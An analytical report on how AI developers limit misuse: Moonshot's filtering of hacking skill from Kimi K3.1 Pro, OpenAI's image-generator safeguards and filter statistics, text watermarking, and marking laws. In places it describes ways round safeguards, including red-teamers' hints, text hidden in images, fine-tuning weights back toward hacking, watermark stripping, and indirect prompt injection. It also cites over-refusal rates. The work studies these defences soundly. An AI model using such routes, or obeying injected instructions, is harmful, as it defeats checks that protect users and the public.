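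At the same time, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could apply on behalf of their staff. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a smaller programme. OpenAI still banned approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation. If an unverified user made a request that looked risky, OpenAI could send it to an older, less capable model. Anthropic also uses classifiers that block advanced offensive requests, according to The Decoder.

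Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but decided not to offer to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had models as good.

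The limited release resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but the delay has a clearer use because software companies can repair flaws during it. Nobody could do much to prepare newspaper readers for GPT-2. The drawback is that the organisations Anthropic chose tend to be large. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might benefit more from the model than Microsoft does, but be less likely to get it.

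An identity check is also weak evidence of good intentions. A verified employee can turn dishonest, and a thief can take over an approved account. The check does make users easier to trace and makes it harder for banned users to open new accounts. It seems best suited to requests that are usually legitimate, where refusing everyone would do a lot of harm. Moonshot was about to publish its model's weights, so it couldn't rely on such checks and had to change the model itself.

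### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage in which a developer refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks, here from hundreds of subjects, and receives a reward when it succeeds.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training continued. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) summarises the company's explanation that some of the ability came from security-related text in the *mid-training* data, which is used between general training and the final practice exercises, and the rest from security tasks among those exercises. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous, since somebody had included the security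 tasks, but they were a small part of a much broader programme.

Moonshot removed the security material from both places and kept the general programming tasks. To measure the effect, it compared the result with a version made the same way without the filter. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test. It uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs many web services. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit, run its own commands on an isolated copy of the system, and retrieve hidden text to prove it succeeded. It gets up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length.

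The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The model was told that each program had a flaw and was given a hint about it, so the 81.0% doesn't measure how often it could find an unknown flaw in a large program and break in.

Outside tests at the model's launch also found a large improvement over Kimi K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm:

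| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's exploit test | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% | Not published |
| Cyber Index (combined security score) | 41% | 64% | Not published |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general work by coding agents) | 13% | 67% | Not published |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 47% | 52% | Not published |

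### Why the drop was so small

The filtered version kept about five sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3, so most of the gain didn't depend on the security material that Moonshot removed.

Percentage points understate the filter's effect when scores are this high. The unfiltered model failed 9.5% of the tasks and the filtered one failed 19%, so the filter doubled the number of failures. Allowing three attempts also hides part of the difference. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the filtered model, which solved 81% of tasks in three attempts, would succeed in about 43% of single attempts (1 − 0.57³ ≈ 0.81), and the unfiltered model in about 54%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but the difference would matter less to an attacker who can try as often as they like than to one who has a single chance.

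The most likely explanation for the small drop is that hacking and programming require mostly the same skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it behaves, test the guess and keep going when it fails. A good programmer does the same when fixing a bug. The Artificial Analysis scores fit this explanation. Kimi improved enormously on long practical tasks but only slightly on academic questions, so it seems to have become much better at completing tasks without learning much more. Irregular's view that the best models excel more in reliability than in knowledge also fits this explanation.

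But Moonshot's experiment didn't test whether a model could learn to program without learning to hack. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks, and Moonshot describes filtering only the later training. The new model presumably kept what Kimi K3 knew about memory errors and network attacks and learned to use it better through the extra practice. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, by contrast, the filtered models had never seen most of the relevant biology. A fair comparison would require training a large coding model from scratch without security material, which would be very expensive and might produce a model that can't recognise an insecure login page.

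The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's training data may, in effect, have been filtered by accident. An adviser to the American government has accused Moonshot of *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Claude. Because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, those outputs would contain few good examples of exploits, which could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench. The accusation is unproven, and if the explanation is right, the protection didn't last. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was far better at exploits, even though Moonshot had removed security material from its later training.

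### Whether the filter achieved its aim

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

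AISI tested the published model on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones, and reported the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro did about as well on these ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had managed this before. The defences included real-time antivirus software and fully patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi completed one of the ranges in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, but ten attempts are far too few to say which is better. Neither completed the hardest range.

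This broadly supports Moonshot's claim that it had not advanced the frontier. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it thinks the gap has held. Organisations with early access to a closed model therefore have roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities they find with it before anyone can download a similar model.

Comparing a model with the frontier is a questionable way to judge its misuse risk, though. Criminals need the best model that will help them, and closed models come with classifiers, account checks and the risk of a ban. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't have to trick it into helping. An open model that only matches an older closed one in ability can therefore still give criminals help they couldn't get before.

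Whether it did so also depends on the other open models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test. The filter thus moved Kimi's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, however, Kimi scored 64% and a version of V4.1-Flash scored 57%. A criminal who could already download DeepSeek's model probably gained less from Kimi's release than the raw scores suggest.

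### Could somebody train the skill back in?

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune them on hacking material. Antipov wrote at the model's launch that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the weakened skills, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method would keep working.

There are two reasons to expect restoration to be easier than it was for biology. The filtered Kimi already solves most of the exploit tasks, so training only has to improve an existing skill rather than teach a new subject. An attacker also doesn't need an expert to grade the model's work, because a program can check whether an exploit retrieved the hidden text and reward the model automatically. No check this easy exists for whether a virus would spread.

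The model's size is a more practical obstacle. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far too large for an ordinary home computer to run. Training the model takes even more equipment. This should stop most of the people who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion at home from doing the same to Kimi, but not a government or a well-funded gang. The obstacle is also temporary if smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

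Restoring the missing skill wouldn't be worth the trouble for many attackers, because they could instead let the existing model try a few more times or give it a manual on the relevant kind of flaw.

### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot's announcement, two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. The draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted one, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The additions include 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

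The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malware and for mutating it to evade antivirus software, a danger OpenAI's researchers had raised about Codex. It would restrict but not ban tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the ministries cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The proposals were still open for public comment in late October.

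Treating malware more strictly than vulnerability discovery makes sense, because defenders have much more use for a list of their own flaws than for a program that evades antivirus software. This distinction works well enough for a product built for one purpose, but is harder to apply to a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can find a flaw, write the exploit and repair the code, and can be downloaded by anyone abroad. The final rules could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best coding models if they covered every model with those abilities, but limiting them to specialised tools would leave out the models that AISI now finds capable of attacking a simulated company network.

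## ChatGPT Images: pictures that carry written instructions

Developers designed most of their checks against dangerous instructions to work on models that answer in text or code. An image generator can also deliver instructions once it can draw legible words. ChatGPT gained a generator that could draw them reliably in March 2025, when OpenAI began replacing DALL·E 3 with one built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* promoted the lettering as making image generation "a tool for visual communication". OpenAI also relaxed several of its rules on faces and offensive symbols at the launch.

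### From blanket refusals to narrower rules

Joanne Jang, who had published OpenAI's early misuse figures for DALL·E 2, was by then in charge of how its models behave. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, because they tend to weigh a small everyday benefit, such as a better joke picture, against the worst possible misuse, and rarely count the pictures that a ban prevents people from making.

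Some of ChatGPT's old refusals were themselves insulting. It refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these traits were offensive.

Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could make pictures of adult public figures, which OpenAI had tried to block entirely in DALL·E. These pictures were subject to the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful content as edits to uploaded photographs of other adults. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. Users could also make hateful symbols such as swastikas for educational or neutral purposes, as long as the picture didn't clearly praise an extremist cause.

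OpenAI stayed cautious elsewhere, refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and blocking edits to realistic pictures of children. To enforce the rule on children, it built a classifier that found 97% of the realistic children in a test set of almost 4,000 pictures. But one in five of the pictures that the classifier labelled as realistic children showed something else, and it correctly labelled only 78% of realistic adults. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer children, which seems right because refusing to edit someone's holiday photograph does very little harm.

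Critics focused on public figures. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) argued that a more powerful and less censored generator would add to fears about deepfakes, and noted that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know that they could. The technology site BGR objected to how easily ChatGPT would now make deepfakes. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, wondered whether many public figures would rush to opt out.

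An opt-out list is a weak protection against political deception, because the politician has to know about the list before somebody makes the fake. But the old ban also stopped honest cartoons. Red-teamers used hints to get around it in DALL·E 3, and the same hints may well work against an opt-out list.

A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for people who aren't public figures. An opt-out list would do little for them, because a fake of them usually starts from an uploaded photograph. Their protection therefore depends on how well OpenAI checks each edit. OpenAI conceded that users might bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. For example, a picture of a woman's front door may frighten her without triggering any filter.

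Narrower rules also require the filters to make finer distinctions. OpenAI measured mistakes in both directions, using thousands of conversations in which red-teamers had tried to get round the rules. With only the prompt and output filters, 4.5% of the results broke the rules and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, violations fell to 2.9% but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. For violent, abusive and hateful pictures, wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The chatbot evidently still made some of the old blanket refusals despite the new policy. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, its refusals made almost no difference to either rate.

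### Instructions for making dangerous substances

The addendum acknowledges that, without safeguards, the new generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". OpenAI tested whether it would produce images containing advice on committing crimes and found few violations, although the red-teamers supplied only 25 of the test cases. For catastrophic risks, the company relied on its earlier tests of GPT-4o.

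OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. This generator could fill a picture with dense text, and in its *thinking mode* it could search the web and reason about a request before drawing. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), OpenAI asked it for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins and other dangerous substances. An expert on biological weapons examined the results and judged a limited number of them accurate enough to potentially help a novice.

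OpenAI responded by treating the generator as if it had high biological capability. It adapted its biological safety policy for images and uses a model that can read pictures to check all of the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested this check on 772 images and reported recall comparable to that of similar checks on text, but did not give the figures. It also reviews past conversations for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts.

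Written instructions in a picture clearly raise the same policy concerns as they would in text. OpenAI could start from its existing text policy, but it needed a check that could interpret images to enforce it.

The uplift from the pictures is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't state how many of them worried the expert, or whether a novice could have found the same help with a search engine. A labelled drawing of the equipment might be more useful than a paragraph. Or the picture might only get text past a filter, in which case checking the picture restores the protection that already existed for text.

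Removing biology from the generator's training data would presumably be a poor alternative, because the generator can look up the missing information in thinking mode.

### Hacking answers inside an image

In the same system card, OpenAI dismissed the risk of hacking, reasoning that image models can't "create and execute code" in a way that would let attackers operate on a larger scale.

OpenAI tested whether Codex would write malware even though Codex couldn't run its own code. An image generator can't run code either, which is a good reason to think it can't do what a coding agent does, but a user could ask it for a picture of a program and use ordinary text-recognition software to turn the picture into code.

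A picture would be an awkward way to deliver exploit code, because one wrong character can stop a program from running and a long exploit wouldn't fit in a single image. Hacking advice would be easier to deliver this way, because an explanation of how to attack a server can still be understood with a few spelling mistakes.

By September 2026, OpenAI had decided to test the risk by adapting hacking and biology tests it had written for language models, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). The generator had to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, by the same criteria it would use for text.

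Both versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, stayed below the "High" threshold for hacking and for biology in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution but describes no similar precaution for hacking.

The method is a sensible way to test whether a text model's knowledge appears in pictures, but OpenAI published no scores, so readers can't tell how far below the thresholds the models were. A model may also do worse when it has to draw its reasoning than when it can write it, so a low score could reflect bad lettering as much as missing knowledge. The biology result doesn't contradict the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because a generator can fail a test and still draw an accurate infographic about one particular toxin.

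### How the checks on Images 2.0 fit together

Classifiers first screen each request to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and refuse it if it breaks the rules. A safety model then checks the prompt and any uploaded picture, and can stop the generator from starting. If the generator produces an image, the safety model checks it before the user sees it.

In version 2.5, OpenAI began analyzing the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. Either may look harmless alone. "Make the shirt see-through" is a reasonable instruction for a shop's picture of a mannequin but a harmful one for an ordinary school photograph.

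To measure how well the checks on 2.0 worked, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and generated 3,112 images from them. Another model graded each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to count 685 violations. It then determined which violations each check would have caught.

The check on finished images caught 598 of the 685 images, or 87.3%. The check on prompts caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. Together, the two checks caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27.

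The prompt check was clearly the weaker one, but it was still worth having because the two checks tended to fail on different images. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 images, not far below the actual 27. A prompt check can miss visual synonyms, because the words are harmless and only the picture shows the problem, while an image check can miss something the user openly asked for.

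OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the results were safe. This figure is a weaker measure of the filters than the 96.1%, because it includes 2,427 images that broke no rule. It is more useful for estimating what a persistent user could get. One image in 115 broke the rules and got past both checks, so somebody who kept trying prompts like these would need roughly 340 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. A user who found a prompt that worked could reuse it. Limits on how fast people can generate images, and bans for those who keep hitting the filters, would therefore help here as they do with text.

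In thinking mode, the results came about differently:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated policy | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3% of violations) | 357 (76.9% of violations) |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
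| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

OpenAI trained the thinking model to respond to harmful requests with safe pictures. The model did this so often that OpenAI had to rerun the prompts to collect enough violations to study. The filters had lower recall in thinking mode, meaning they caught a much smaller share of the remaining violations, perhaps because the model had already avoided the obvious ones. A user was about equally likely to see a forbidden picture in either mode, though thinking mode would look less safe if judged by recall alone.

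Unlike the 2025 addendum, neither of these 2026 system cards gives a false positive rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI achieved its recall partly by blocking more harmless pictures, which Jang had wanted to move away from.

### Sexual and hateful prompts

OpenAI gives separate results for each kind of prompt in its tests of Images 2.5. These are some of the figures for Sunburst:

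| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Users rarely saw a forbidden picture, and the rate was about the same for sexual and hateful prompts, but for different reasons. The filters blocked almost nine in ten of the sexual prompts. For most of the hateful prompts, the generator produced a picture that broke no rules, so there was little for the filters to block.

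This is probably because of what the prompts ask for. A prompt for an explicit sex scene is hard to follow without drawing something explicit. A prompt that insults an ethnic group can easily produce an ordinary picture of some people, and OpenAI's rules allow even a swastika in some contexts. The generator's training may also steer it away from hateful pictures more than from sexual ones.

Without the filters, up to nine in ten of the sexual prompts could produce a forbidden picture, compared with about one in eight of the hateful ones. This matters little while OpenAI keeps the generator on its own machines, but a developer that published the weights of a similar model would have much more reason to worry about sexual pictures.

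The prompts about wrongdoing had the worst result. Among those that didn't lead to a safe picture, more than a fifth got through, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for sexual prompts. OpenAI doesn't define the category in detail, but it presumably includes instructions for theft or fraud. A filter can recognise a naked body by its appearance, but it has to interpret the text to recognise harmful instructions. The percentages may be based on small numbers, and OpenAI warns that the sample size limits their precision in some categories.

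The figures also aren't comparable between system cards. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% of images in April's test and 1.64% in September's, when OpenAI used it as the baseline for 2.5. OpenAI tested the same model both times, but with different prompts.

A small failure rate lets through more forbidden pictures as use grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported in November that people were making 4 billion images a week, more than half a billion a day, compared with 2 million a day on DALL·E 2 in September 2022. If one request in 10,000 resembled OpenAI's test prompts, and 1.09% of those succeeded, users would get about 600 forbidden pictures a day. Nobody has published the real share of such requests.

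### Marks in pictures and marks in words

Developers also mark their generators' output so that others can tell where it came from. These marks mainly help against deception, and they don't stop anyone from following the instructions in a picture.

OpenAI marks its images in two ways. Each file contains C2PA metadata, a digitally signed record of the file's origin in a format that many companies share. This record is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't keep it. Since Images 2.0, OpenAI has therefore also added an invisible watermark to the picture, and in version 2.5 it used SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. A picture can contain millions of pixels, and software can change many of them slightly without anybody noticing.

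Plain text has no space for metadata (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works*), so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would do the same with Claude's.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) describes how text watermarking works. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A secret key, combined with the preceding text, determines which tokens count as matches, and the model slightly favours those. Anyone with the key can later check whether the text contains more matches than chance would produce.

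Watermarking works only where more than one word would fit. There is practically only one way to continue "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called". In Every's example, a 55-word paragraph has eight places where another word would fit. The watermarked version matches the key in seven of them, compared with four for ordinary writing.

Eight places aren't enough to be sure that a paragraph is marked. If an ordinary word has an even chance of matching, about one unmarked paragraph in 28 will match in at least seven places by luck. Three such paragraphs, or 165 words, have 24 places, and the chance that an unmarked text will match in at least 21 of them is about one in 7,200. The United Nations University notes that the EU's code of practice on marking excludes text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Many of the comments that Chinese propagandists requested from ChatGPT would fall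 below that limit.

Code leaves a model even less room for choice than prose of the same length. The rules of a programming language fix much of the punctuation, and the program won't run unless each command has its exact name. The model can choose freely mainly in the comments and the names it invents, and a programmer can delete the comments and rename everything without changing what the program does. The person with the most reason to hide where a piece of malware came from can therefore do so with almost no effort.

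Claude's text watermark can also fail in longer prose. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may not survive heavy rewriting or mixing with other writing. It can also appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. A detected mark is therefore evidence that Claude processed the text, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof that a student or a press officer didn't write it. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* adds that on some older models the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses its words.

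Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects to the method itself and considers it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues about the text's origin. In a reply summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, says that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code has a minimum length.

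Bontcheva is defending her own work, but the effect on an office memo is surely tiny. Gruber still has a point about text that doesn't apply to images. Readers see every word but don't look at individual pixels, and a writer may have a reason to prefer "strong" to "solid". A text watermark can change the wording even if readers can't detect the watermark.

### Which outputs the law requires companies to mark

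Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The article doesn't list computer code as a separate type of output.

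Since August, the Act has also required those who use generators to label content that looks authentic but isn't, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that the duty is narrower for text, where it generally applies only to text published to inform the public about certain matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

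Propagandists are unlikely to label their own work, even if the law requires it. The provider's duty to mark output is more promising against them because it doesn't depend on their cooperation, although they can avoid the mark by using a model that doesn't add one.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August 2026. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in their systems' output and let users add a visible one.

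| Law | Outputs that providers must mark | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, video and audio | August 2026 |

Ball objects that a provider can comply fully with the EU's marking rule while someone who receives a fake picture in a group chat still can't tell it is fake, because the mark is meant for machines to read and most people can't use the detectors. California's law partly meets this objection by requiring each provider to offer a free detection tool. But the tool only has to recognise that provider's own output, so the recipient may have to try several companies' tools, and none of them will identify a picture from a generator that added no mark.

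## Studies that compare misuse across text, images and code

Most of the cases so far concern one generator at a time, so they can't show whether people misuse images more than text, or whether a fake picture is more convincing than the same lie in writing. Fewer studies compare the modalities directly.

### Counting reported misuse

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, who worked for Google DeepMind and related organisations, sorted the cases by tactic and by the kind of output involved:

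| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Inventing people or accounts | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Faking events, evidence or documents | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery of adults | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Using or altering a real person's likeness in other ways | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
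| Infringing intellectual property | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tailoring messages to their targets | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfeiting a brand or product | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 |

The totals add up to more than 191 because one case can involve several tactics or kinds of output.

Images and text appear in almost the same number of entries overall, but people used them for different things. Of the 34 entries for sexual material, 31 involve images or video and only two involve text. Text is more common in bulk content, such as low-quality books written for sale on Amazon. Entries about invented people are split evenly between text and images, since a fake account needs both a face and a biography. Impersonation relied mostly on cloned voices and faked video, which the early debates about GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 hardly covered.

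The table has no column for code, although the researchers' definition of generative AI includes it. When they sorted tactics by the user's goal, only three of 249 entries were for cyberattacks.

This skew probably reflects news coverage more than it reflects crime. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists favour sensational stories, and that covert uses such as disguising malicious code may go unreported. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon is easy to report and to show to readers. The search terms may have added to the skew, because the manual search included "deepfake", "DALL-E" and "Midjourney", but no coding assistant by name and no word such as "malware".

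A later count also has very little data on code. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from two public databases. Text accounted for 219, images for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49, and the other 62 involved systems with several kinds of output. The researchers had planned to count code separately but found only three incidents, so they merged them with text.

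Text has a much bigger lead partly because this study includes unintended harm. Text often caused harm because a model presented false statements as fact, whereas malicious use was the leading cause of harm from every other kind of output. Malicious use was involved in 198 incidents in total. When the researchers could identify the tool used to make a fake nude, that tool was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

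Three incidents out of 499 is a very low figure for code, but it doesn't show that such misuse is rare. A hospital whose files have been stolen usually can't tell whether a model wrote the thief's program, whereas a woman who finds a fake nude of herself can report it. A few months after this study, Anthropic published the case of a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations.

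Neither count shows how risky each kind of generator is per use, because nobody knows how many essays, pictures and programs people generated over the same period. The counts are better evidence of what people use each kind for.

### The German catalogue of risks

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security lists risks that could arise, whether or not anyone has reported them. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Models*, compiled the catalogue for companies and public authorities, at first for language models only. The January 2025 edition added image and video generators, and it marks which of the three each of its 28 risks applies to. Grouped by where the risk comes from, the marks fall as follows:

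| Source of the risk | Text, image and video | Text and image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Attacks on the model | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 1 | 6 |

Three quarters of the risks apply to image, text and code models alike, but fewer than half of the misuse risks do. Most of the shared risks come from how developers build and run the models. For instance, someone can plant harmful examples in the training data of any model that learns from the web, or extract private material from the trained model.

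Fake content, fake identities and the re-identification of people in anonymised data are the three misuse risks that apply to text, image and code generators. Re-identification works differently in each. A language model might identify someone by combining the places and companies mentioned in an anonymised court judgment with news reports about the same case. An image generator might produce several versions of a face whose eyes were covered by a black bar, which somebody could then compare with a database of faces. A developer could cover both under "re-identification" in its rules, but would need different filters to detect them.

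The catalogue counts code as text because language models write it. Four of the six text-only risks involve code: insecure code, writing malware, tricking programmers into installing malware, and attacks on applications that automatically run code a model writes.

An attacker can look for software packages that a model recommends but that don't exist, then publish malware under one of the invented names. A programmer who follows the model's advice installs the malware. Codex created a similar danger when it completed the misspelled names of malicious packages, but in this attack the attacker takes the name from the model's own mistake. Checking package names against a list of trusted ones would help, but essays and pictures have no equivalent check.

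The other two text-only risks concern models that read other people's writing. In an *indirect prompt injection*, for example, somebody hides an instruction in a web page or email, and a model asked only to summarise the text follows the instruction. Alt and colleagues note that this could in principle happen to image and video generators too, but they knew of no realistic case where the resulting picture did harm.

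The only risk marked for text and images but not video is gathering knowledge for crime. The example given for images is that a generator might draw a diagram of a computer network, which is fairly mild. Fifteen months later, ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew infographics about dangerous substances, some of which were more worrying. The mark was right, but the example understated how far the concern would carry over to images.

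A mark in the catalogue means only that a risk is relevant to a kind of model; the risk may be more serious for one kind than another. The catalogue groups pornographic fakes with invented product reviews and propaganda as fake content, so it treats pornographic fakes as a shared risk, although those in the media reports were almost entirely images and video. The catalogue is a good checklist for a company that wants to add pictures to a text product, but it doesn't show where the company should spend most of its effort.

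### Is a picture more persuasive than words?

Many rules for image generators assume that people believe what they see more readily than what they read. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each clip, a participant watched the video, read a detailed transcript that also described the visuals, or saw nothing.

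The researchers asked participants who had seen a message whether the events in it really happened, and asked all participants whether they agreed with its main claim. The two answers can differ, because someone can be certain that Bernie Sanders called for free college tuition and still think free tuition is a bad idea.

The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

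| Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened: video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim: video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share the message: video over text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the claim: text over no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.26 means that the average viewer was more convinced than about 60% of readers that the event took place. An advantage of 0.08 puts the average viewer ahead of only about 53% of readers. The largest effect any clip had on attitudes was smaller than the smallest effect any clip had on belief.

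The study used real clips, so it doesn't measure how well a fake deceives. It also made all the participants pay attention. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that a video might catch the eye of somebody scrolling through a newsfeed when text would not. If so, a propagandist might get more from video than the experiment suggests, because it would reach more people rather than because it would be more persuasive.

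For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfakes, including one of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio version 44% and the text version 42%. The video made people think slightly worse of Warren than the other versions did, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The video did no more damage than an ordinary attack advertisement.

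In a second test, participants had to pick out deepfakes from a set that included real clips. Only 21% recognised a fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Viewers seem to have judged the clips partly by how plausible the events were, which would explain why a shocking fake doesn't gain much from being on video.

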